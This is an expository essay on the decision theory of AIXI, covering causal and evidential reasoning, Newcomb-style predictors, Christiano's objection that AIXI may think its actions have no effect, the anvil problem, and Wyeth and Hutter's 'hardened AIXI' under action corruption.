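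If the hidden state has no influence on the action, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the two rules agree. This is why Savage's rule, which takes as given a function $P_a$ from actions to probabilities of percepts, causes no difficulty in a dualist model. Everitt and colleagues note that it is usually clear what $P_a$ should be in such a model. For an agent playing chess, for example, causal and evidential reasoning give the same result. They differ only when something connects the agent's choice with the state of the world by a route other than the action's effects.

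### Petting the cat

In the case of the parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats, known as the toxoplasmosis problem, the infection supplies that connection. Suppose that the infection rate is 0.2, and that 0.9 of the infected and 0.3 of the others pet a cat when they meet one. Then the infected who pet make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the population, and the uninfected who pet make up 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Among those who pet, the proportion infected is

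$$P(\text{infected} \mid \text{pet}) = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.24} \approx 0.43.$$

Among those who do not pet, the probability of infection is 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. If the agent instead treats petting as an input, the probability stays at 0.2 whether or not the agent pets.

Everitt and colleagues give petting a utility of 1 and infection a utility of −10. With those values and the rates above, the two ways of reasoning lead to opposite choices.

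| Treatment of the action | Infection if it pets | Infection if it abstains | Utility of petting | Utility of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.43 | 0.03 | −3.29 | −0.34 |
| As an input | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | −2 |

An agent that treats the action as an input pets the cat and gains exactly the pleasure of doing so, but one that treats it as evidence would refuse unless petting were worth more than about 3.9, nearly four times its actual value. The two agents also disagree under the rates Everitt and colleagues use, with half the population infected and petting rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The evidential values are then −7 for petting and −2 for abstaining, and the causal values are −4 for petting and −5 for abstaining.

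AIXI's version of the problem replaces the hidden state with two environments, one with weight 0.2 in which the agent falls ill and one with weight 0.8 in which it stays well. Both take the action as input and add a reward of 1 for petting. The rates at which infected and uninfected agents pet cats, 0.9 and 0.3, do not appear in this version because environments produce percepts, not actions. AIXI could learn such rates for other people by watching them, since it receives their behaviour as percepts, but it has no way to apply the rates to itself.

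AIXI can still discover an infection through its own experience. If the parasite works by making cats more pleasant to touch, the extra pleasure is part of the reward, and receiving it would raise the weight AIXI gives to the infected environment. AIXI would then be learning from what followed the petting, not from its decision to pet.

### How closely the two rules match

Most decisions come after a long history, so Everitt and colleagues extend the model to many steps. The hidden state may now influence every action and every percept. Writing $h_t$ for the history before step $t$, they show that a causal agent predicts its next percept by

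$$P(e_t \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h_t)\,P(e_t \mid s, h_t a_t).$$

AIXI predicts its next percept by

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_t a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_t)\,\nu(e_t \mid h_t a_t).$$

The two formulas have the same form, with the unknown environment $\nu$ in place of the hidden state $s$. In both, the belief about the unknown depends on the history but not on the current action $a_t$. The action affects only the prediction under each state or environment. An evidential agent would also condition its belief on the action, using $P(s \mid h_t a_t)$. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe AIXI's mixture as "explicitly causal".

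AIXI also matches a causal agent in how it treats future actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent makes the same prediction for the next percept whether it intervenes on its next action alone or on its whole future policy. The same is true of AIXI, because an environment writes each percept before it reads any later action. For evidential agents, the choice between action and policy matters, so evidential decision theory has two versions.

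Wyeth and Hutter's description needs qualifying, however, because AIXI's model never contains a connection between the agent's choice and hidden facts. Causal decision theory starts with a world in which such a connection may exist, then deliberately ignores it when evaluating an action. The two give the same answer for a single decision about the cat, but their answers can differ over longer histories or when the causes are uncertain.

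### What past actions can teach

The first difference is in how the beliefs $P(s \mid h_t)$ and $w(\nu \mid h_t)$ arise from the history. Apart from a constant that makes each set of beliefs add up to 1, they are

$$P(s \mid h_t) \propto P(s)\prod_{i<t} P(a_i \mid s, h_i)\,P(e_i \mid s, h_i a_i), \qquad w(\nu \mid h_t) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{i<t} \nu(e_i \mid h_i a_i).$$

The causal agent applies the do-operator only to the action it is now considering. Once that action is in the past, the agent treats it as evidence, like anything else it remembers, so its belief includes a factor for each past action. AIXI's weights have no such factors. AIXI treats neither its past actions nor its current one as evidence.

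Suppose each agent has petted one cat and has seen no symptoms that would reveal whether it is infected. The causal agent now believes it has the parasite with probability 0.43. This rises to 0.69 after a second cat and 0.87 after a third, while AIXI's probability stays at 0.2. Suppose that after the first cat, a doctor offers to remove the parasite for a fee of 4 before it does any harm. The causal agent expects to lose 0.43 × 10, or about 4.3, if it isn't treated, so it pays. AIXI expects to lose only 2, so it declines.

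The causal agent treats its record of petting cats as evidence of infection, and AIXI does not. The causal agent is right if the parasite influenced the agent's past choices, and AIXI is right if the agent's policy was immune to the parasite. AIXI cannot consider which is true, because none of its hypotheses is about the source of its actions.

The difference can also make the causal agent behave evidentially when it plans ahead. Suppose the illness shows only one step after the petting, and there is no doctor. The causal agent evaluates that later step using the beliefs it would hold by then. The petting would then be a past action, so the agent's belief in infection would be 0.43. Everitt and colleagues' definition therefore values petting at −3.29 and abstaining at −0.34, as the evidential calculation did, and the agent leaves the cat alone. Their sequential examples do not show this behaviour,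 because the first action in each is equally likely whatever the hidden state. AIXI values petting at −1 and abstaining at −2 however long the symptoms take to appear.

### Causes without a causal graph

AIXI also lacks a causal graph. The do-operator is defined only for a distribution with a causal graph, so someone using the 2015 model must first decide which facts belong to the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that the causal agent's choice can depend on that decision. In the cat problem, one could remove the infection as a separate state and specify only that an agent who pets the cat falls ill with probability 0.43 and an agent who abstains falls ill with probability 0.03. Every observable action and percept has the same probability as before, but the intervention now has no link to cut, so the causal agent declines to pet the cat. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open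 question what general principle should determine which facts belong to the hidden state.

AIXI's choices are the same whether one regards its mixture as many weighted environments or as a single environment with a great deal of chance in it, because its predictions are the same either way. But nobody can give AIXI a graph showing that the parasite, rather than the petting, causes the illness. Its mixture includes a program in which petting is followed by illness with probability 0.43, and another in which illness has probability 0.2 whatever the agent does. AIXI weighs these programs using only its prior and its percepts. If illness came more often after petting in AIXI's own record, for whatever reason, AIXI would increasingly treat petting as a cause of illness.

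The version of causal decision theory that Everitt and colleagues use relies on prior knowledge of what causes what. AIXI can rely only on what regularly follows its actions. What an action causes and what regularly follows it usually coincide, since an action's effects do follow it, but they may differ in Newcomb's problem.

### Why Newcomb's problem does not fit

An AIXI environment can respond to anything the agent has already done. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor needs only this ability. Before the game, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor makes its prediction after seeing whether the agent has signed. Under the contract, taking one box is better by $1,000, so the predictor expects the agent to do that and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Signing thus leaves the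 agent with $700,000. If the agent refuses to sign and thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty, it can expect $501,000 from taking both boxes. That is less than $700,000, so a causal agent signs. AIXI could make the same choice for the same reason, because the signature is on the action tape before the predictor acts.

In the original problem, the predictor responds to how the agent chooses, which the tape does not record. The difficulty is clearest when the agent sees inside the opaque box before choosing. An accurate predictor fills the box for an agent disposed to take one box and leaves it empty for an agent disposed to take both. At the start of the game, both agents have the same record of actions, so each environment in AIXI's mixture must give a full box the same probability for both, and AIXI cannot represent a predictor that treats them differently.

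If the agent learns what was in the box only after choosing, AIXI can represent the game in two ways, neither of which includes a real prediction. In his slides, Hutter models simultaneous moves by requiring the environment to produce its move before it reads the agent's. Such an environment fills the box with some probability $q$ that does not depend on the current action. Taking one box is worth $q \times \$1{,}000{,}000$, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so AIXI takes both, as causal decision theory recommends.

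However, the mixture also contains programs that read the action first and then decide what the box contained. Nothing rules them out, because the formalism records when AIXI receives a percept and not when the events behind it took place. Suppose AIXI has played many rounds, has always taken one box, and has always found the million. A program that fills the box only for those who take one box fits this record, and so does a program that always fills it. If the first has weight $w$ and the second has the rest, taking one box in the final round is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth

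$$w \times 1{,}000 + (1 - w) \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,w.$$

AIXI takes one box again if $w$ is above 0.001. A causal decision theorist who knew that the predictor had sealed the box in advance would take both boxes, whatever had happened in earlier rounds. So AIXI can make the same choice as an evidential decision theorist, but because it suspects that its choice fills the box.

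Savage's rule does not specify what $P_a$ should be here. For AIXI, the prior determines $P_a$, and the result may reflect a false account of how the game works.

### Hoang's theorem

A predictor who studies the agent can cause a deeper problem than Newcomb's. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) divides an agent into Emma, a system that forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, a system that makes the decisions. Emma assigns a probability to each decision Dan might make. Hoang assumes that none of these probabilities is zero, because Emma could not calculate the expected reward given a decision with zero probability. A decision is counterfactually optimal if, by Emma's estimate, no other decision has a higher expected reward.

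Hoang proves that for any number of options $n$ there is a problem in which Emma must assign a probability of at least $1 - 1/n$ to Dan's deciding badly. In the proof, Dan will choose one of $n$ closed boxes. Emma is certain that a predictor knows her data and her prior and can therefore calculate the probability she gives to each choice. She is also certain that the predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first box to which she gives a probability of at most $1/n$, and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because $n$ probabilities that were all above $1/n$ would add up to more than 1.

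For example, suppose there are three boxes and Emma expects Dan to choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prize is in the second box, because that is the first one with a probability of at most one third. Emma can work this out, but she gives Dan only a 0.3 chance of choosing that box, so she thinks he will probably choose a wrong one. She cannot solve the problem by expecting Dan to follow her advice. If she became confident that he would choose the second box, its probability would rise above one third, and the prize would be in another box.

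Hoang infers that decisions may or may not be counterfactually optimal, and that no procedure can guarantee that they are. The theorem does not imply that Dan will choose badly, since he may open the right box despite Emma's low expectation. It also does not depend on the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning. Hoang defines expected rewards by conditioning and avoids the do-operator, which he regards as an addition to purely Bayesian reasoning. But Emma knows where the prize is, so an intervention would give her the same value for each box as conditioning does. The problem arises because the reward depends on the agent's prediction of itself.

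AIXI makes no such prediction. Hoang explains its escape in terms of what its environments can respond to. Their outputs depend on past percepts and on actions up to the latest one, but they cannot depend on AIXI's policy or on its uncertainty about its own decision. In his notation, the expected reward for a decision $X$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid X \wedge \mathbb{P}[X] = p] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid X \wedge \mathbb{P}[X] = q]$$

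for all values of $p$ and $q$. The predictor in the proof violates this condition, because it removes the prize from any box that Emma thinks Dan is too likely to choose. Hoang considers the restriction unrealistic. An agent that is part of the world is open to analysis by others in that world, who can then make its rewards depend on what they find.

His treatment of Newcomb's problem shows when such analysis matters. In his version, the predictor uses all its data to form a probability $\omega$ that the agent will take one box, then puts the million in the opaque box with probability $\omega$. If the predictor knows nothing about the agent beyond what the agent itself knows, $\omega$ equals the agent's own probability. The agent's choice is then no evidence about $\omega$, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 even for an agent that reasons by conditioning. If the predictor may know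 more, the choice is evidence about $\omega$. Suppose the agent thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both, and expects the predictor's extra data to have moved $\omega$ to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances. Taking one box raises the expected value of $\omega$ to 0.52, and taking both lowers it to 0.48. That difference is worth $40,000, compared with the $1,000 in the transparent box. Taking one box would be better even if the extra data moved $\omega$ by only about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

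For an agent that reasons by conditioning, treating the action as a free input therefore does no harm in this problem as long as nobody knows more about the agent's choice than the agent does. AIXI's environments satisfy that condition by construction, but the world AIXI acts in may not. No program can work out AIXI's choices in general, but suppose a predictor could, and in each round it put a prize in one of three boxes, always avoiding the one AIXI was going to open. AIXI would find an empty box every time. A program that reads the choice and leaves the chosen box empty would fit this record perfectly, and under that program no other choice would have done better. An agent that picked a box at random would win a third of the time.

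## The objection that AIXI could conclude its choices have no effect

Every program in AIXI's mixture of environments receives the agent's actions on an input tape, but a program can ignore them. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably give almost all its weight to a program that ignores the tape. The agent would then assign little probability to its decisions having any effect on reality, and Christiano expected it to begin "behaving completely erratically".

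### Two models of one machine

Christiano imagines an agent, A, running on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire, W1, carries percepts into the box, and another, W2, carries A's actions out. The universe follows laws that A can infer, and a short program can describe the laws and the initial conditions. Specifying the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits.

In what Christiano calls Model 1, W2 takes its values from A's action tape, physical law governs everything else, and A receives whatever arrives on W1. In Model 2, physical law governs the whole universe, including W2 and the computer in the box, and the program does not use the tape. W2 still carries the right signals because the simulated computer produces them.

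Both models predict every percept correctly. Model 2 is shorter because it needs no instructions for finding W2 and setting its voltage at the right times. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits, which would give Model 2 about $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of Model 1. He thinks this estimate understates the difference.

The two models make the same predictions about everything A does and differ only about what would follow if it did otherwise. Suppose A sends a 1. Under Model 1, a 0 on the tape would have put a 0 on the wire, and the world might have gone differently. Under Model 2, a 0 on the tape would have made no difference, because the simulated computer would still have sent a 1. A can't find out which model is right by sending a 0 next time, because the physical computer would compute that 0 too, and Model 2 would therefore predict it.

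One commenter on the post objected that A would quickly find out whether its output wire was intact. It would, but this wouldn't help it tell the two models apart. While the wire is intact, both models predict correctly, and if somebody cut it, a simulation of the universe would include the cut. The odds between the two models never change, as with any two environments that agree along the path the agent takes.

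### Why the no-effect model drops out

A might still act sensibly even if it gives Model 2 nearly all the weight, because Model 2 gives every action the same value. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth (2025) replies to Christiano that such considerations "would probably just cancel out". He regards this as the normal expectation for an agent that is unsure whether its actions matter.

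Suppose, for example, that Model 1 needs only 20 more bits than Model 2, so its weight is $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of Model 2's. The agent has one pull left and two levers, L and R. Under Model 1, L gives a reward of 0.5 and R gives 1. Under Model 2, the expected reward is 0.7 whichever lever is written on the tape.

| | Pull L | Pull R |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under Model 1 (weight about 0.00000095) | 0.5 | 1 |
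| Reward under Model 2 (the remaining weight) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected reward | 0.69999981 | 0.70000029 |

The agent pulls R because its total is larger, though by less than half a millionth. The formula selects the action with the larger total, however small the margin. Only Model 1 affects the ranking, and this would be true even if Model 1 needed 10,000 extra bits, so that its weight had some 3,000 zeros after the decimal point.

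The result also holds for long plans. The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is a weighted average over environments, so the environments that ignore the tape contribute a constant $C$:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = C + \sum_{\nu \text{ responds to actions}} w(\nu \mid h)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

The policy with the highest total also has the highest sum on the right. An exact agent that considered only Models 1 and 2 would therefore act as if it were certain of Model 1. It would not give up any reward to find out which model was true, because the answer could not improve its choices.

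Christiano had already written that Model 2 contributes nothing important to the calculation, and asked whether A might therefore behave appropriately "for a surprising reason". He thought it would not, because the mixture contains other models that do respond to the tape.

### Models with odd exceptions

Christiano gives an example, Model 3, that he calls intentionally silly. It is the same as Model 2, except that if A ever outputs one particular 19-bit string, A receives a large reward on the next step. Model 3 fits A's record as well as the others do, provided A has never output that string. It is only slightly longer than Model 2, so if Model 1 needs 10,000 extra bits, Model 3 has far more weight than Model 1.

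Under Model 2, no action is better than any other, so A would send the string to see whether the reward arrived. When it didn't, A would rule out Model 3 and move on to Model 4, which has a different string. Christiano adds that A would not behave exactly this way, because many other models would also affect its choices. He claims that these models, rather than Model 1, would determine A's behavior, and that the result would almost certainly be arbitrary.

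Wyeth's cancellation argument does not remove Model 3, since Model 3 gives different actions different values. Its influence depends on how its weight compares with that of Model 1. Suppose each model of this type needs 60 bits more than Model 2, of which 19 spell out the string. There are $2^{19}$ strings of that length, so together these models have $2^{-41}$ of Model 2's weight. If Model 1 needs 20 extra bits, it outweighs all of them together by about two million to one, and A will mostly ignore them. If Model 1 needs 10,000 extra bits, any one of them outweighs it by a factor of $2^{9{,}940}$. Testing would not help much then, because models with strings of more than 9,000 bits would still be shorter than Model 1, and A could never try all those strings.

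On-policy convergence, the theorem that AIXI comes to predict the reward of its own policy correctly, doesn't rule out A spending its time sending strange strings. Model 2 already predicts A's rewards correctly and has nearly all the weight, so A's estimate of its own reward is accurate from early on, even while it sends them.

Another commenter argued that models like Model 3 should cancel each other out. For every model in which a string adds some amount to A's utility, there is another in which the same string subtracts it. The two should be equally complex, and if A sends the string and nothing happens, both models lose weight equally.

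Christiano had already considered in his post whether all the strange models might cancel, and called this "outlandishly unlikely". If one model in a pair is one bit longer than the other, it has half the weight, so half the effect of the shorter model is left over. If Model 1 is 10,000 bits longer than the strange models, even a tiny remainder would far outweigh it. Whether the two models in a pair have the same length depends on the universal machine that runs them.

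Even perfect symmetry would not always be enough, because A can react to what it finds. Suppose A has ten chances to send a string. In one model it gains 0.1 each time, and in a second model of equal weight it loses 0.1 each time. If A has to decide in advance whether to send the string all ten times, the expected gains and losses cancel. But A can send it once, then continue if it gains and stop if it loses. It would gain 1 in the first model and lose only 0.1 in the second, so trying the string has a positive expected value. AIXI tests an unfamiliar lever for the same reason. The commenter's argument works for effects that can happen only once, and only if the agent learns nothing useful from them.

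Some exceptions might be harder to test. Suppose a program runs physics as Model 2 does, but sets the reward to 0 forever if the tape differs from what the simulated computer sends. A can never refute this program, because the simulated computer does whatever A does. Suppose A has ten pulls left and expects the computer to choose L, which gives 0.5 per pull. Under Model 1, R would give 0.6 per pull, so switching would gain 1 in total. Under the other program, switching would lose 5. A therefore stays with L unless Model 1 has more than five times the other program's weight, which requires Model 1 to be at least three bits shorter.

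This program is less of a threat than Model 3 in one respect. Model 3 may be thousands of bits shorter than Model 1, but this program is unlikely to be. It has to find the computer's output in the simulated universe before it can detect a difference, and the code for finding that output accounts for much of Model 1's length.

Some alternatives to Model 1 do not lead to bad behaviour. A commenter described programs that suppose A's code outputs the action on the tape, then infer what would follow in a world containing that code. An agent guided by such a program could reason about copies of itself. Christiano replied that training might teach A to behave like such an agent, but he doubted that training could ever make A believe the program.

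### How much shorter the no-effect model is

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much longer Model 1 is than Model 2. Wyeth's other reply, that AIXI "does not work like this", is relevant to that difference in length. Hutter's formalism gives every environment the actions as an extra input, so programs do not have to explain them. Wyeth argues that as long as the actions A sees itself perform match its record of its choices, that record explains the actions perfectly and more simply than any physical explanation could.

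However, both of Christiano's models already receive the tape as input, so it doesn't add to the length of either. Model 1 needs extra bits to specify where in the universe the actions take effect. If a program has to simulate the whole universe to predict A's percepts, the simulation already produces the right signals on W2, and using the tape instead makes the program longer.

Wyeth's reply is stronger where a program can predict the percepts without simulating A's computer. One commenter's example is a device that copies A's output back as the first part of its input. A program that ignores the tape would need enough physics to recompute everything A does, but copying the tape takes very few bits. Something similar may be true of a robot that watches its own arm. "The arm moves as the tape directs" is a short rule, and a program without it would have to compute the robot's decisions. Christiano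 asserts that similar problems arise when A has only a local model of its surroundings, but he does not work through an example.

In reply to the example of the copying device, Christiano said that a physical simulation of the universe includes a description of A, so A's outputs appear on W2 with nothing added. This is true of a program that simulates the universe, but it doesn't show that such a program is the shortest one for A's percepts. Model 2 still has to locate W1, and a commenter asked how many more bits it would need to find W2 from there. Christiano conceded that the figure of 10,000 bits seemed substantially too high, but he thought the number was still large enough for his argument, though nobody in the discussion calculated it.

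Model 2 also requires a program that can simulate A. No program can simulate exact AIXI in general, because AIXI's policy is not computable. A program might still match AIXI's actions on a particular history, for instance if AIXI always pulled the same lever. Christiano first supposes that A runs on an ordinary computer and still performs perfect Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI. No real machine could do this, so the practical question is what an approximation would do.

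### What an approximation would do

A computable approximation has its own difficulty with Model 2. To find out what Model 2 predicts, A would have to simulate a world containing A, which would itself be simulating a world containing A, and so on. One commenter concluded that no computable approximation would consider such a hypothesis. Christiano agreed that A could not simulate itself but did not think this ruled out believing Model 2. He wrote that he cannot simulate a human being either, yet he can learn a model in which human behaviour results from physical law.

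In his post, he explains how A's limits might still protect it. A can easily check that Model 1 gives the right value for nearly every bit on W2, since it only has to compare the wire with its own record, but it has time to check Model 2 on only a few. If A gives Model 2 even odds of being right about each unchecked bit, Model 2's weight halves every time. A gap of 10,000 bits would then disappear after 10,000 unchecked bits, and Model 1 would begin to outweigh Model 2.

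Christiano would not rely on this, because good behaviour that depends on an AI failing to realise something is fragile. He also expects a competent system to avoid the mistake. A sensible way of estimating probabilities would give some fixed probability to Model 2 matching every bit, instead of letting the model's probability shrink without limit. The system might also know that an algorithm produces its outputs, because knowing this would help it compute.

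His remaining reason is that A might observe its own hardware. Suppose it can see the circuit that drives W2. Model 1 must then predict the circuit's state from physics, and that state determines the value on the wire. Reading the value from the tape therefore saves almost nothing, so Model 1 loses most of its advantage.

Approximation can also undo the cancellation of Model 2. In the lever example, R was better than L by 0.00000048. If A estimates each value separately, with random errors of around 0.001, the errors are about 2,000 times larger than the difference, and A chooses almost at random. With a gap of 10,000 bits, ordinary computer arithmetic would round the difference to zero. Sampling can miss Model 1 entirely. If A draws 1,000 environments according to their weights, and Model 1 has a millionth of the weight, the chance that Model 1 appears at all is only about one in a thousand.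 An agent that uses Thompson sampling, acting as if a randomly drawn environment were the true one, would nearly always draw Model 2 and find every action equally good.

A designer who knows which part of the calculation the actions share can avoid these errors. An agent could estimate the value of Model 2 once and use the same figure for every action, so that any error in it cancels. Or it could leave out programs that ignore the tape, as a commenter on Christiano's post suggested. That would not change an exact agent's choice, and it would let a sampling agent use its samples on models in which the choice matters. It would not remove Model 3, which responds to the tape in only one case.

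### How far the claim of erratic behaviour goes

When a commenter asked why Model 2's probability should matter if Model 2 has no influence on decisions, Christiano answered that if Model 2 is more likely than Model 1, behaviour is "basically guaranteed to be arbitrary". This does not follow just from Model 2 being more likely. With a gap of 20 bits, Model 2 is about a million times more likely than Model 1, but Model 1 can still outweigh all the odd exceptions. Christiano's argument also requires that many unbalanced exceptions fall between the two models in length. He gave reasons for believing this, but no proof. Wyeth finds the argument unconvincing but has not proved the opposite.

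The closest proved results are Leike and Hutter's on bad priors. If only models like Model 2 remained, AIXI would be in the same position as under their indifference prior, where only its tie-breaking rule determines its choice. They also show that, for any policy, a dogmatic prior that punishes departures from it can make it the only optimal policy for an agent with a fixed lifetime, as long as the agent has followed it so far. But these priors are specially constructed, and Christiano's claim is about an ordinary one.

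Wyeth regards the choice of machine as a way to encode knowledge, and does not consider the results on bad priors a defect of AIXI. He notes that people can correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history to learn from. A history in which somebody sends an odd string and nothing happens would eliminate the models that predict a reward for it. But there are far too many strings to cover this way, and no history in which the tape always matches the computer's output can distinguish Model 1 from Model 2.

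Christiano limited the scope of his argument, telling a commenter that AIXI works fine in the setting it was designed for and that he did not think anyone expected it to work well when it was very powerful and embedded in the universe. He also did not think that believing Model 1 would make A safe, because an agent that believes its choices reach W2 from outside physics has no reason to protect the computer that makes them.

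In a later comment on the post, Wyeth says the discussion mainly applies to interference with AIXI's actions and to a different design, in which the agent's hypotheses must predict its own actions as well as its percepts. He says he has built an approximation of that design that seems to work acceptably in practice, but he gives no details of the tests. Wyeth and Hutter focus on such a variant in their attempt to prove the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI when it is part of the world it acts in.

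## The view that an agent should recompute its choices and detect interference

Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could discover that its choices are made by a physical machine. People can discover this about themselves, because a surgeon who stimulates a patient's brain can change what the patient does. They eventually found that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The definitions match for every history AIXI can produce by itself but differ on what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

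### The gap in the definition

If AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward from the start, that definition determines what it does after every history it can produce, apart from ties, because the mixture gives every finite sequence of percepts a positive probability. Wyeth and Hutter note that the definition does not determine what AIXI does after off-policy histories.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two agents that differ only in their off-policy behaviour. The first always takes action A. The second does too, except that it would take action B after one particular history in which it had just taken B. Neither agent ever actually takes B, so both receive the same reward in any environment that responds only to actions. Alexander and colleagues then consider an environment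 that can simulate the agent. It first simulates what the agent would do after the history with B, then gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 otherwise. The first agent receives 1 and the second receives 0, although they take the same actions.

AIXI's mixture contains no environments that simulate AIXI in this way. The gap matters for AIXI when a fault or a person changes one of its actions, so that an off-policy history actually occurs.

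The usual way to fill the gap is to apply the expectimax formula to every history, taking the recorded actions as given. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game. AIXI sees the screen and the buttons the friend presses, then takes over the controller. It can learn from the friend's mistakes what the buttons do, but it draws no conclusions about why the friend pressed them.

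This works well if a tutor chose the earlier actions. It works badly if they came from damage to AIXI itself.

### Damage that AIXI cannot learn about

The best-known version of this worry is the anvil problem. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, traces it to a 2008 comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI can predict that an anvil will flatten a computer and that its own percepts will stop. But no environment in its mixture describes how the computer's state affects AIXI's choices, and its planning rule assumes that it will keep choosing the best action at every later step.

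This does not prove that AIXI would drop the anvil, and Wyeth has said he has never seen anyone argue the point very rigorously. For example, AIXI might have watched an anvil crush a similar robot and expect its own percepts to end the same way. But under the usual extension, AIXI cannot learn from minor damage the way a person can learn to fear heavy blows to the head by noticing that lighter ones impair their judgement.

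Wyeth illustrates this with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. This is action corruption, in which interference replaces an agent's chosen action with another before the chosen one takes effect.

Suppose the robot decides each morning where to work, then performs ten actions there. On the clean floor, each action earns 0.5, or 5 a day. In the radioactive room, lifting a piece of debris earns 1 and dropping it earns nothing. The robot always chooses to lift, but radiation turns eight lifts in ten into drops, so it earns about 2 a day.

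AIXI's record of a typical day in the room contains two lifts, each with a reward of 1, and eight drops, each with a reward of 0. It correctly infers that lifting is rewarded and dropping isn't, so it expects a total reward of 10 the next day from lifting every time, and goes back to the room. Wyeth writes that AIXI would keep returning with a plan to "just behave properly" this time.

AIXI can keep expecting 10 and receiving 2 indefinitely, because on-policy convergence does not correct the estimate. That theorem applies when the policy being evaluated generated the history, but here the policy and the radiation generated it together.

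Wyeth contrasts such cases with a game from the researcher Nate Soares. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could crack the box and take all ten, but this requires a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Wyeth does not think this is a good example of AIXI's limits, because an approximation of AIXI that controlled which calculations its hardware ran could learn the consequences of running them. He suggests changing the game so that the heat causes the agent's computer to make unintended decisions, which AIXI would not learn to predict.

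Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that a policy satisfying this rule is optimal for a world in which nothing alters its actions, even if something does. Such policies "will also not detect and avoid self damage". Methods that compare whole policies by the total reward they actually receive account for the alterations.

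### Hardened AIXI

Anyone who knows what the robot was trying to do can easily see the radiation's effect. AIXI can work out what it was trying to do, because its choice is a fixed function of the history if it breaks ties consistently. Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that does this. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

At step $t$, hardened AIXI ignores its record of past actions and keeps only the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}$. It first calculates the action AIXI would take before receiving any percept, $a^*_1$. Next it calculates what AIXI would do after taking $a^*_1$ and receiving $e_1$, which gives $a^*_2$. It continues in the same way up to the present:

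$$a^*_k = \pi_A(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{k-1} e_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, t,$$

where $\pi_A$ is AIXI's policy. The agent then takes the last action in the list, $a^*_t$, which is the best continuation of the reconstructed history.

Every history in this calculation contains only actions that AIXI would choose, so it never uses the part of the policy that the definition leaves unspecified. If nothing has interfered, the reconstructed history matches the real one, and hardened AIXI acts as AIXI would. It therefore has the same expected reward from the start and satisfies the weaker definition of an optimal policy. It does not satisfy Leike's stricter definition, which requires the best continuation of every recorded history.

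After a day in the radioactive room, the robot's reconstructed history contains ten lifts, of which about two earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned nothing. The robot therefore gives more weight to environments in which lifting usually fails in that room. Its estimate of the reward from another day there falls towards 2, and it moves to the clean floor once the estimate is below 5.

Ordinary AIXI would also learn this if the fault were in a cable between the computer and the arm. Its record would then show what it chose, and it would treat the failed lifts like any other fact about the world. An agent that recomputes its choices can also learn about faults that change both the record and the movement.

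The method takes more computation, since at step 1,000 the agent has to recompute its 999 earlier choices. Wyeth estimates that approximating hardened AIXI to a given accuracy takes about $t$ times as long at step $t$ as approximating AIXI, but is no harder in terms of computability. He also compares the method to the "reality check", a transformation by Alexander and colleagues that, in their experiments, seemed to improve some standard learning agents in certain environments that simulate the agent.

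### Wyeth's theorem

Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI under action corruption earns what ordinary AIXI would earn in an environment that contained the corruption.

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $h'_t$ be the history before step $t$, with the actions that really took effect. A function $f$ describes the corruption: $f(a'_t \mid a_t, h'_t)$ is the probability that action $a'_t$ takes effect when the agent chooses $a_t$. If there is no interference, $f$ gives probability 1 to $a'_t = a_t$. An agent with policy $\pi$ then behaves as if it had the corrupted policy $f \circ \pi$:

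$$(f \circ \pi)(a'_t \mid h'_t) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a_t, h'_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h'_t).$$

One can also treat the fault as part of the world. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that reads the agent's chosen actions, alters them according to $f$, and passes the results to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i, h'_i).$$

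The sum covers every sequence of actions that might have taken effect. If $\pi_H$ is the policy of hardened AIXI, the theorem implies that

$$V^{f \circ \pi_H}_{\mu} = V^{\pi_A}_{\mu_f}.$$

The left side is the expected reward of hardened AIXI when $f$ corrupts its actions in $\mu$. The right side is the expected reward of ordinary AIXI when it has full control of its actions in $\mu_f$.

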